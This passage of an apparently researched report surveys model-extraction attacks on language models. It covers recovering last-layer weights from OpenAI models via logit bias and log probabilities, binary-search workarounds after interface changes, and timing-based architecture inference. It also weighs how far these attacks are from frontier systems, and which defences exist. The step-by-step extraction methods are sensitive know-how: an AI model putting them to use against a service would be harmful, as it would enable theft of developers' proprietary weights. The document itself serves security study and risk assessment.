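Here 5 is the sum of the two layers' separate responses, and 3 comes from the first layer's effect on the second. An attacker who measures the output at several values of s can solve for both.

This measurement needs high precision. At s = 1,000, the output is 1005.003. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 4 apart at that size, so a BF16 target would return 1004. FP32 would preserve the last term to within about 1%. A third layer would add a term in 1/s², which at this scale is too small for FP32 to resolve. A smaller s would make these terms larger but harder to separate.

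Lin and colleagues ran their targets in binary128, a 128-bit format with about 34 decimal digits, compared with 16 for FP64. The attacker can't supply this precision, because the target has to compute in it. Their attacker also receives the final vector for every token, before the model converts these vectors into next-token scores.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | One | Several |
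| Feed-forward network | ReLU with biases, or SwiGLU without | SwiGLU without biases |
| Position information | None | Rotary encoding, known to the attacker |
| Size of targets | Up to 1,049,088 parameters | Small |
| Weights | Random | Synthetic |
| Target's arithmetic | FP64, FP32, FP16 and BF16 | binary128 |
| What the attacker sees | Last token's vector | Every token's vector |
| What the attacker recovers | Effective parameters | A functionally equivalent model |

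No published attack appears to handle a transformer that combines several blocks, 16-bit arithmetic, trained weights and an output limited to the last token. Zheng and colleagues list multiple blocks and trained language models as future work, along with position information and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

Position information may be the easiest of these to add. Rotary encoding rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. A single token would still get an attention weight of 1, and a zero token would still have scores of zero, so the first two stages should work as before. The seven-token sequences would need a new formula, as would Kim and Kim's repeated tokens.

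Adding blocks is harder, and combining the two existing methods wouldn't be enough. The terms that reveal how layers interact are the first to disappear in 16-bit arithmetic. A joint fit tolerates rounding better and could in principle cover several blocks, but it needs an accurate starting point, and nobody has shown how to get one for a stack of blocks in low precision.

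## What has been recovered from deployed language models

Researchers have recovered only the last layer of weights from deployed language models, along with a few facts about their architecture. In 2024 they recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and measured the width of three others. The attacks on deployed models use ordinary text as input, whereas the attacks on transformer blocks need chosen vectors. They also require numerical information about the model's next-token scores, which OpenAI and Google have since made harder to get by changing their interfaces.

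### Measuring a model's width

A language model ends with a matrix that turns its final hidden vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector might have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. Each list of 100,000 logits then depends on only 4,096 numbers, so the model can't produce most lists of that length. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses this restriction to find the model's width, which is the number of entries in the hidden vector.

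Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. Its last layer has two weights for each token: (2, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (1, −1) for D and (−1, 2) for E. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (4, 3), but the attacker sees only the logits.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
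| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is 0.75 times the first plus 0.35 times the second. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, so all the outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane inside a five-dimensional space. The plane's dimension, two, is the model's width.

With thousands of prompts, the attacker finds the dimension from the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in different perpendicular directions. In this example they are 18.4, 9.4 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2. In practice, rounding makes the remaining values slightly larger than zero, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next. An error of 0.01 in one logit would raise the third value to at most 0.01, which is over 900 times smaller than the second.

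The researchers first tested this on six open models with widths of up to 8,192. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because the model used only 757 directions at normal precision.

Rounding is a much smaller problem here than in most extraction attacks, because the attacker never subtracts two nearly equal outputs. Four of the six models ran in FP16. Storing another copy of Llama-7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to the result.

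The attacker can also build a version of the last layer from the same table, using the logits from prompts 1 and 2 as its weights. Token A's weights are then (6, 10) instead of (2, 0). Prompt 3's hidden vector becomes (0.75, 0.35), and A's logit is still 6 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.35 = 8.

This version differs from the true layer by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, called a linear change of basis. At a width of 4,096, that matrix would have 16.8 million entries, about 4% as many as the layer would have with a vocabulary of 100,000.

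### Getting the logits from a commercial service

OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could combine the two features to read any token's logit.

Suppose the likeliest token has a logit of 10 and an unlikely one has a logit of 2. The attacker adds 20 to the unlikely token's logit, and the token then appears in the top five with a log probability 12 higher than the other token's. Subtracting the 20 gives −8, the true difference between their logits. This works because log probabilities are logits shifted by the same amount for every token, so the shift cancels in the difference.

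One of the five places goes to the most likely token, which serves as a reference, so each query reveals four new logits. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the model's width can skip most of these queries, because the number of tokens whose logits they need is only slightly larger than the width.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

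| Model | Width | Cost of finding width | Last layer | Cost of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

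OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered weights with the real ones, after choosing the change of basis that brought them closest. The typical error was between 0.0005 and 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. The researchers then deleted the data from the attack.

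The outputs of ada and babbage also revealed that both models use LayerNorm. LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it, which removes one dimension. If the attacker subtracts the average output from every row of the table, the measured width falls by one for a LayerNorm model, as it did for ada and babbage, and stays the same for an RMSNorm model.

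Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a third version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the model look wider. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but width is a poor guide to total size if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI has not published the width, so the guess is unconfirmed.

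Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service returned one of several slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They identified each version by the gap between its two highest log probabilities and kept the versions separate. This took more queries, which they estimated would raise the cost of collecting enough outputs from $500 to about $2,700.

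*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that a single response can reveal a model's number format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. For example, softmax might shift logits of 17.25, 16.5 and 16.125 to log probabilities of −0.7871, −1.5371 and −1.9121. The gaps are still 0.75 and 0.375, both multiples of 0.125. FP32 logits would rarely give such regular gaps.

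Zhang and colleagues used 20 log probabilities from one query to find that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 had FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had BF16 logits. This finding applies only to the logits, which a service can compute in FP32 even if the rest of the model runs in 16 bits.

### How the interfaces changed

The method used in the OpenAI experiments was discovered in 2020 but published only in March 2024, after the affected companies had been warned. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log probabilities at every position of a long prompt, which had let an attacker collect many outputs with a single query.

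In response to the warning, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. Users noticed around 3 March 2024. One wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the reported log probabilities. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, customers could by then see 20 log probabilities instead of five. Google also changed its interface, but the researchers did not describe how.

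OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but still possible. If a customer can still influence which token the model picks, they can find a logit by binary search. For example, if a token loses to the likeliest one with a bias of 8.0 but wins with 8.1, its logit is between 8.0 and 8.1 below the likeliest token's.

The researchers got this down to 3.7 queries per logit by adjusting many tokens at once. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that no method could use much less than half that number. When they could also see the biased log probabilities, they needed 0.25 queries per logit.

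In July 2026, OpenAI's help page on logit bias still listed the feature as available for some models, with values from −100 to 100. It isn't clear how many current models support it. A company could prevent the attack by removing the feature or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, but either change would also rule out some legitimate uses.

A company can also disguise the width. The researchers added 256 fake dimensions to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and filled the extra part of the hidden vector with random numbers. The attack then produced a width of 1,024, though the model's predictions barely changed. A width measured today is therefore less trustworthy than one measured before the attack was public, unless the company confirms it.

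### From any change of basis to a rotation

The normalization step before the last layer reveals more about the unknown matrix. It gives every hidden vector nearly the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the logits shows how the layer stretched it. (The learned gain counts as part of the last layer here.)

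In the example above, all three hidden vectors have length 5 and therefore lie on a circle. In the attacker's version, they are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.35), which lie on an ellipse. If the attacker writes each vector as (p, q), the first two reduce the equation of the ellipse to

p² + b·pq + q² = 1

Substituting the third vector gives 0.5625 + 0.2625b + 0.1225 = 1, so b = 1.2. Half of b is the cosine of the angle between the first two hidden vectors, and 0.6 is the correct value for (3, 4) and (5, 0).

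The attacker can now reconstruct all the hidden vectors with the right lengths and the right angles between them. Only a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, remains unknown. This reduces the unknowns from four matrix entries to one angle in two dimensions, and from 16.8 million numbers to 8.4 million at a width of 4,096.

No query can reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden vectors throughout the model and adjusting every layer's weights to compensate would leave every output the same. Normalization would work as before, since rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

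The 2024 experiments demonstrated this refinement only on Pythia-14M, a small open model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) repeated it with a more reliable fitting method on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The method recovered the ellipsoid accurately, but slightly underestimated its size because of the constant ε in the normalization.

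Production models are much harder because an ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. At a width of 4,096, the attacker needs about 8.4 million outputs to recover the ellipsoid, but just over 4,096 to recover the layer up to a change of basis. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $151,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.

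The computation's running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. From tests at widths of up to 256, the researchers estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that extrapolating this far gives only a rough estimate, and a large computing cluster would be much faster. But the equations for a width of 4,096 would still take up about 560 terabytes of memory in FP64.

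The researchers see this difficulty as useful because it would make a model's log probabilities very hard for an outsider to forge. Anyone who knows the ellipsoid can still easily check whether a set of log probabilities came from that model.

### Estimating the architecture from less information

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a newer attack, NightVision. It assumes that the service returns the log probability of only the token the model picks, and it needs neither a logit bias nor a list of likely tokens.

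The attacker can't choose which log probabilities to see, so they send each prompt many times and collect the ones returned. To compare prompts, they need the same tokens to appear for all of them. They therefore use prompts of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, because the model then spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They also raise the temperature setting so that unlikely tokens appear more often.

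Ellis and colleagues sent 20,000 such prompts, each up to a million times. They put the log probabilities in a table and removed prompts and tokens until no gaps remained. The drop that indicates the width is gradual in this smaller table, so a program estimates where it occurs and rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128.

In tests on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, the method's estimate of the width was wrong by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for eight others. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but the worst estimates for other models were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, even a million samples per prompt weren't enough to bring the true width within the program's search range.

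NightVision estimates depth from response times. The attacker sends very long prompts and asks for one token of output. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, the response time is roughly

time ≈ β × depth × width × ℓ² + α

The attacker finds β and α by timing open models of known size, then solves for the target's depth. To estimate the parameter count, they assume the target has the same proportions as a typical Llama model.

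For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were within 53% when the attacker already knew the width. When the attack had to estimate the width too, the average errors on larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

These results come from open models that the researchers ran themselves, so they don't show how well NightVision would work on a commercial service. In the timing tests, each model handled one request at a time. A commercial service may process requests in batches, split a model across many processors and reuse earlier computations, which would all affect response times. However, when the researchers calibrated the method on one type of Nvidia chip and used it on another, the errors were similar.

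The attack is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per target, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. For a rough estimate of the width, it uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack.

Some of the commercial interfaces that Liu and colleagues list give an attacker more access than NightVision assumes. But the interfaces for the GPT-5 series and Claude return no log probabilities, so the width attack wouldn't work on them.

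An attacker who sees only text would have to rely on other clues. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Bojie Li that estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it has memorized.

### Why these attacks stop at the last layer

The last layer is unusually exposed to extraction because it is linear, has far more outputs than inputs, and is followed only by softmax. The attacker doesn't need to know the layer's inputs, because any sufficiently varied set of prompts reveals the subspace in which its outputs lie.

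The conditions that let an attacker recover the last layer do not hold for the transformer block before it. An attacker who has the last layer can calculate the final hidden vector for any prompt, up to the unknown change of basis. But that vector is the normalized sum of the last block's output and the vector it received from earlier blocks, and different pairs of vectors can have the same sum. If the sum is (3, 4), the last block might have added (2, 3) to (1, 1), or (0, 4) to (3, 0).

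Both parts generally have the same width as the sum, so counting dimensions doesn't separate them. The block is also nonlinear, so a mixture of two outputs doesn't correspond to the same mixture of two inputs. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports no obvious way to extend its attack to a second layer.

Starting from the input side doesn't help either. The attacks on complete blocks need chosen input vectors, but someone who sends text can't supply them and doesn't know the tokens' vectors.

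*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is a lack of information, not technique. In a toy model of width 64, the inputs to a feed-forward layer varied in only eight dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the layer's first weight matrix had no effect on any output.

A working copy may still be possible, because it wouldn't need weights that never affect the output. The inputs to a real model's layers probably vary in a much larger share of the available dimensions than in the toy model. Khilar also considers only the set of hidden vectors a model can produce, whereas a real attacker knows which prompt produced each one. Text queries may therefore reveal more about the inner layers than the toy model suggests, but nobody has shown how to use this information.

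No paper from 2026 appears to report recovering inner weights from a deployed model through queries. The last layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total.

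## How far the tested networks are from frontier models

The largest complete transformer block in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues has about a million parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, but two models with public weights give an idea of the difference in size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with about seven times as many parameters.

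Depth, 8-bit arithmetic, expert routing and the text interface are probably bigger obstacles than the difference in parameter count, because more queries of the same kind wouldn't get past them. Extracting one block as wide as Llama's might take about 100 million queries, which is a lot but not absurd.

### Three models compared

The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, and those for Llama from Meta's published specifications.

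| | Largest extracted block | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.05 million | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Layers | 1 | 126 | 93 |
| Width | 256 | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 128 | 96 |
| Feed-forward width | 1,024 | 53,248 | 3,072 in each of 896 experts |
| Arithmetic | FP64 to BF16 | BF16 | Mostly 4-bit weights, 8-bit intermediate values |
| Input | Any vectors within set limits | Text | Text and images |
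| Output | 256 numbers | Text, sometimes with a few probabilities | Text |

Kimi K3's dimensions should also apply to the newer K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with further training. K3.1 Pro's weights are public too, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Llama has about 390,000 times as many parameters as the extracted block. It has 126 blocks, each roughly 3,000 times larger than the extracted one. Extraction has worked fairly well on wider layers, and Shi and Fu recovered an isolated feed-forward layer with 24 million weights, about 1/110 as many as one of Llama's. But on networks with more layers, extraction has usually failed or needed far more precision.

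The laboratory attacker also knew the type of network, all its dimensions and the constants in its normalization. An outsider attacking a closed model would have to guess these, and K3 shows how much there may be to guess. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, only 24 of K3's 93 layers use softmax attention. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory as it reads each token. Each layer can also draw selectively on the outputs of much earlier layers, whereas an ordinary residual connection adds all earlier outputs together.

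These choices break some steps of the published attacks. For example, the block attack starts with a single token, because attention then multiplies the normalized token by a fixed matrix. K3's softmax layers multiply the result by a gate that depends on the token, so the matrix is no longer fixed. The gate might be nearly constant for very small inputs, which could make this step work again, but nobody has tried it.

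The feed-forward activation is different as well. The attacks on SwiGLU layers query x and −x, and the average of the two answers is half the product of the gate sum g and the value sum u (times an outgoing weight). K3 uses a function called SiTU, which *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives as

4·tanh(g/4)·σ(g) × 25·tanh(u/25)

where σ is the sigmoid. Since σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, the average for opposite inputs is

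½ × 4·tanh(g/4) × 25·tanh(u/25)

For small sums, tanh(t) is close to t, and this is again approximately g·u/2. An attacker could probably adapt the method, but would first have to find out which function the model uses.

### Queries for one block as wide as Llama's

Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries in each stage of their attack. It depends on the width d, the number of heads H, the size r of each head's query and key vectors, and the feed-forward width m. Llama has d = 16,384, H = 128, r = 128 and m = 53,248. For a SwiGLU block in BF16, the formulas give:

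| Stage | Formula | Largest tested block | Llama-size block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the heads | 8 + 128d | 32,776 | 2,097,160 |
| Feed-forward network | 36m | 36,864 | 1,916,928 |
| Head directions | 16 + 180d | 46,096 | 2,949,136 |
| Value matrices | 36H(d + 1) | 74,016 | 75,502,080 |
| Score matrices | 8rd | 65,536 | 16,777,216 |
| Joint refinement | 50d | 12,800 | 819,200 |
| Total | | 268,088 | 100,061,720 |

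Sending 100 million queries one at a time would take an attacker 12 to 116 days if each query took 10 to 100 milliseconds.

A block of this size built like the tested ones would have 3.69 billion parameters, so the attack would use 0.027 queries per parameter, a tenth as many as for the tested block. But each query returns 16,384 numbers, so the attacker would receive about 444 numbers per parameter, compared with 65 in the experiment. Most of the increase comes from the value matrices, because the attack isolates the heads one at a time and Llama has 16 times as many. A method that handled several heads at once could avoid most of these queries.

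The schedule may also supply too few measurements in places. To separate the heads, the attack fits a polynomial with cubic terms and about as many variables as there are heads. With eight heads, there are 120 possible cubic terms, and the schedule supplies 7,680 measurements for each of the three directions it uses. With 128 heads, there are 357,760 possible terms and 491,520 measurements. If the fit includes every term, the number of measurements per term falls from 64 to 1.4, which leaves little room for rounding errors. The schedule's formulas were not meant as a guarantee at this size, and the attack might need a larger constant in them or a different fitting method.

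Greater width would also make random heads even easier to tell apart, because two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.008 in 16,384. Trained heads aren't random, though, so tests on trained blocks would be more informative than tests on larger random ones.

### Memory for the curvature calculation

The same extrapolation gives an awkward result for memory. To find the gate directions of a SwiGLU layer, the attack works with Hessians (tables of second derivatives). A Hessian is symmetric, so for 16,384 inputs it has

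16,384 × 16,385 / 2 = 134,225,920

different entries. All the Hessians are mixtures of two matrices per hidden unit, and the attack computes a basis for the space these matrices span. The basis has 2 × 53,248 = 106,496 members. In FP64, where each number takes eight bytes, it occupies

134,225,920 × 106,496 × 8 ≈ 1.14 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about 114 terabytes. The basis for the largest tested block takes up only 0.54 gigabytes. Memory grows with d²m, so the Llama-size basis is more than 200,000 times larger, although the block has only about 3,500 times as many parameters.

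An attacker would need a data centre rather than a workstation to store the 114-terabyte basis. About 400 AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and storing it in FP32 would halve the memory needed. The attacker might not need to store it at all, since they get the Hessians from a fitted network and could recompute them as needed. The 114 terabytes is therefore a requirement of the published procedure rather than a limit on extraction.

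The search might even become more reliable in a larger layer. The attack searches the space for matrices formed by multiplying a vector by its own transpose. In the largest tested block, the space has 6% as many dimensions as the space of all symmetric matrices. At Llama's size it has 0.08%, so false matches should be less likely.

Before the search, the attacker has to train an imitation with more hidden units than the target, which here means more than 53,248. This step is a bigger uncertainty. The schedule supplies the same 12 numbers per feed-forward weight as in the experiments, but no test has gone beyond 1,024 hidden units.

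### Shared keys and values

In the real Llama, unlike this imaginary block, the 128 heads share eight sets of key and value weights, with 16 heads using each set. This reduces the block to 3.19 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues didn't test shared weights, but sharing is probably a minor obstacle to extraction.

Suppose two heads share the key weights (3, 1) and have query weights of (1, 2) and (2, −1). Their score matrices are

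(3, 1; 6, 2) and (6, 2; −3, −1)

The two matrices are different, so an attacker can still tell the heads apart. Every row in both is a multiple of (3, 1), and an attacker who knew about the sharing could use this to check or improve the estimates. The value side works the same way, because each head still has its own output weights.

### Why 126 blocks aren't 126 times the work

At 100 million queries per block, extracting all 126 blocks would take 12.6 billion queries only if the attacker could send vectors into each block separately and read its output. In the complete model, the first block's output passes through 125 others before the attacker sees it. To subtract the effect of those blocks, the attacker would need to know their weights, and learning those weights requires control over what enters the blocks.

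The schedule also doesn't include the number of extra queries needed to solve this. The multilayer attack by Lin and colleagues relies on terms that a 16-bit target rounds away.

A model assembled from 126 separately extracted blocks might still be a poor copy. The largest SwiGLU block had an output error of 0.8% in BF16. If every block added an independent error of that size and passed earlier errors on unchanged, the total after 126 blocks would be about 9%. Part of the 0.8% comes from the target's own rounding, so the total might be lower, but any amplification of earlier errors would raise it.

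### The minimum number of text tokens

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of tokens an attacker must receive, whatever method they use. K3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 163,840, so one token can carry at most log₂(163,840) ≈ 17.3 bits. A model with a trillion independent 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. At 17 bits per token, recovering all of them takes at least

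8 × 10¹² / 17 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹¹ tokens

or 470 billion. SemiAnalysis lists K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, which makes the total about $7.1 million. Mistral charges $2.10 per million for its Large 4 model, and at that price it would be about $990,000. Prompts would cost extra. Nobody needs to extract either model, since the weights are public, but their prices give a rough idea of what a closed model might cost.

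These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the price of tokens doesn't rule out theft. For three reasons, though, this doesn't show that theft is possible.

A real token carries much less than 17 bits about the weights, because it could carry that much only if the attacker thought every token in the vocabulary equally likely. If the attacker's copy of the model already gives the right token a probability of one half, seeing that token provides one bit. At one bit per token, the attacker would need 8 trillion tokens, which would cost $120 million at K3's price. Random sampling further reduces the information per token, because part of what the attacker sees is noise.

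Known attacks also need far more data than the minimum. The largest SwiGLU extraction collected 65 numbers per parameter. No text-only attack exists, but as an illustration, one with the same overhead would need about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly $460 million at K3's price.

An attacker can have enough information to determine a network's weights and still be unable to compute them efficiently. In the networks of Chen and colleagues that hide a secret key, a few hundred one-bit answers would normally leave only one possible 256-bit key, but an attacker still can't find it efficiently if the underlying cryptography is secure. Trained language models may be much easier to extract than these networks, but counting bits doesn't show whether they are.

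The limit is also based on recovering every stored bit. A working copy could need fewer bits, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs and small errors may not matter. An interface that returned probabilities would supply more bits per token.

### Text in place of chosen vectors

The attack on a complete block sends vectors of exactly the right length and direction. A customer of a language model sends tokens, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each one in a table that the attacker can't see. This takes away several of the attack's tools at once:

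- *Opposite inputs.* The table almost certainly doesn't contain the exact negative of a token's vector.
- *Tiny inputs and zero vectors.* The attacker can't shrink a token or set it to zero.
- *Small changes.* The attacker can replace one token with another but can't move it slightly.

Repeating a token still works, and so do long sequences. K3's vocabulary also allows about 10⁵² different ten-token prompts, but it is hard to find one that produces a particular vector deeper in the model. If the vectors were random, the chance that one pointed within 60 degrees of a chosen direction in 7,168 dimensions would be around 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Real hidden vectors aren't random, but trying prompts blindly isn't a substitute for choosing vectors. An attacker would need a method that works with whatever vectors the prompts produce.

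Images give an attacker finer control over the input than text does, but K3 first sends them through a separate encoder with 27 layers and 401 million parameters. The attacker would have to extract this encoder, or at least work through it, before they could choose the vectors that enter the language model.

The output side is just as restrictive. To measure the probability of a token that appears half the time to within 0.4%, about the precision of BF16, an attacker needs around 62,500 samples. At K3's price, those samples cost about a dollar and yield one number, while a single query to a Llama-size block would return 16,384 numbers. Log probabilities would remove this cost, but the newest closed models often don't provide them.

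Reasoning models add a further difficulty if the service hides their reasoning, because the attacker then doesn't know the full input that led to each visible token. K3 always writes out its reasoning before answering, but it returns that text to the customer.

### Jumps between experts

In most of K3's layers, a router chooses which parts of the feed-forward network, called experts, to use. *GC-MoE K3* describes how the router scores each of 896 experts, adds a correction to each score, and picks the 16 highest. Each expert has about 33 million weights, slightly more than the largest isolated layer that Shi and Fu attacked. The experts hold about 97% of the model's parameters, which an attack that couldn't handle routing would miss.

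Routing makes the output jump. Suppose a simpler router picks expert A when x is above 0.5 and expert B otherwise, and near that point A returns 5 and B returns 2. An attacker who measures the slope over a step of 0.01 across the boundary gets 300, whatever the slopes of the two experts are. In K3 the jump is smaller, because 15 of the 16 experts usually stay the same. But the contribution of the expert that drops out still falls abruptly to zero, from about a sixteenth of the total if the 16 scores are similar.

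A method that fits a smooth formula to many outputs would have to work out which experts each input used. There are about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16 experts, although the attacker wouldn't need to see them all, because the experts' outputs add up. Rounding could also change which expert is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the same prompt might use different experts on different runs.

If the router distributes tokens evenly, each expert also processes only about one token in 56. An attacker would therefore need about 56 times as many queries to observe every expert a given number of times as to observe a single, always-active expert that many times.

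Jumps might help an attacker too. They are easier to locate than changes in slope, and they occur where two experts have equal corrected scores. If the two corrections are the same, this boundary is flat, and its direction gives the difference between the experts' router weights. Qi and colleagues have already extracted simple networks whose activations contain jumps. None of the attacks in Zheng and colleagues' comparison covers expert routing, so it isn't clear whether the jumps would help or hinder an attack overall.

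### The obstacles ranked

The table starts with the obstacles that attacks have already overcome together and ends with those that no attack on a transformer's inner weights has overcome.

| Obstacle | Best result so far | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, residual connections, several heads, 16-bit arithmetic | One block with a million random weights | In combination |
| Position information | Several small blocks at 128-bit precision | In combination, but not in 16 bits |
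| Many blocks in series | The same experiment | In combination, but not in 16 bits |
| Greater width | Isolated layer with 24 million weights | Alone; up to width 256 in a complete block |
| Trained weights | Isolated layers from language models | Alone |
| Unknown architecture | Layer widths of ReLU networks | Alone |
| Labels as the only output | Small ReLU networks | Alone |
| Shared keys and values | None, but probably a small change | Not at all |
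| 8-bit intermediate values | None for a transformer block | Not at all |
| Expert routing | None | Not at all |
| Text as the only input | Last layer only, using information about logits | Not at all for inner layers |

Attacks that overcome two obstacles separately may not work when both are present. Text input also undermines the multilayer and 16-bit attacks, since each depends on scaling or negating vectors. An attacker facing a deployed model would meet nearly every obstacle in the table at once.

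## What the evidence implies for the risk of weight theft

Nobody appears to have stolen a frontier model's weights through queries, and the published attacks give little reason to expect it soon. The risk is greater for small networks with numerical outputs and for systems that show customers a model's intermediate values. In a test of one such system, researchers used only text prompts to recover weights from every block of two small trained language models. An attacker who wants the weights of a frontier model behind a text interface would probably have more success breaking into the company or recruiting an employee.

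### Warnings and doubts

Aydin Aysu and Ashley Kurian of North Carolina State University think companies should protect their models now. In AlphaGalileo's 2025 press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu says cryptanalytic attacks are "already happening" and becoming more frequent. He says the attacks have worked only on neural networks, but that many commercial AI systems, including language models such as ChatGPT, are neural networks.

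Aysu's comparison between neural networks and ChatGPT was weak at the time, because the attacks Aysu had in mind worked on small ReLU networks that accepted any vector and returned precise numbers, and ChatGPT does neither. The transformer results of 2026 have made the comparison more reasonable, although ChatGPT's interface still gives an attacker much less access. Aysu also gives no example of anyone using these attacks outside research.

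The American research organization RAND (2024) offers a stronger argument for concern in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how thieves might obtain a frontier model. Attackers could extract a phone's secret key by repeatedly running COMP128-1, an early algorithm for authenticating mobile phones, even though engineers had designed it to protect the key. Today's AI architectures were not designed to resist this kind of attack. RAND adds that states have developed new types of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence of safety.

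The comparison with phones is imperfect. A phone's key has 128 bits, while a model with a trillion 8-bit weights has 8 trillion. But an attacker must get every bit of the key right, while a stolen model still works if its weights are slightly wrong.

The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024), calling the attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues "much more theoretical than practical", though he found it really interesting. He gives no reasons in his short blog post, but there were good reasons for his view. The researchers had recovered only the neurons' signs on their largest network, and their method needed ReLUs, 64-bit arithmetic and raw outputs. Ito and colleagues later described exact outputs as "usually invisible" in an abstract circulated by the cryptology association IACR (2025).

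Some of these reasons no longer hold. Attacks now work on smooth activations, attention and 16-bit arithmetic, though not yet on a stack of blocks in 16 bits. The attacker also still has to send chosen vectors and read precise numbers. Schneier's description therefore still fits frontier models, but no longer every neural network.

Kurian and Aysu have also proposed a defence. Extraction depends on telling neurons apart, so they train the neurons within each layer to be similar. They tested this on networks whose weights they could extract in less than four hours. After they retrained the networks, attacks lasting days failed, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

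The defence may protect a network's weights better than its behaviour. In their proof for networks with one hidden layer, Chen, Klivans and Meka replace groups of very similar neurons with much smaller groups that compute nearly the same function. An attacker might likewise copy a defended network's behaviour closely without separating its neurons.

### Small models with numerical outputs

The easiest target for the published attacks is a small network that takes a list of numbers and returns a precise score. A bank might use one to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. If the network had a single hidden layer and returned its score in full precision, an attacker could probably extract it within hours, as Carlini and colleagues did with a network of 100,000 weights in 2020.

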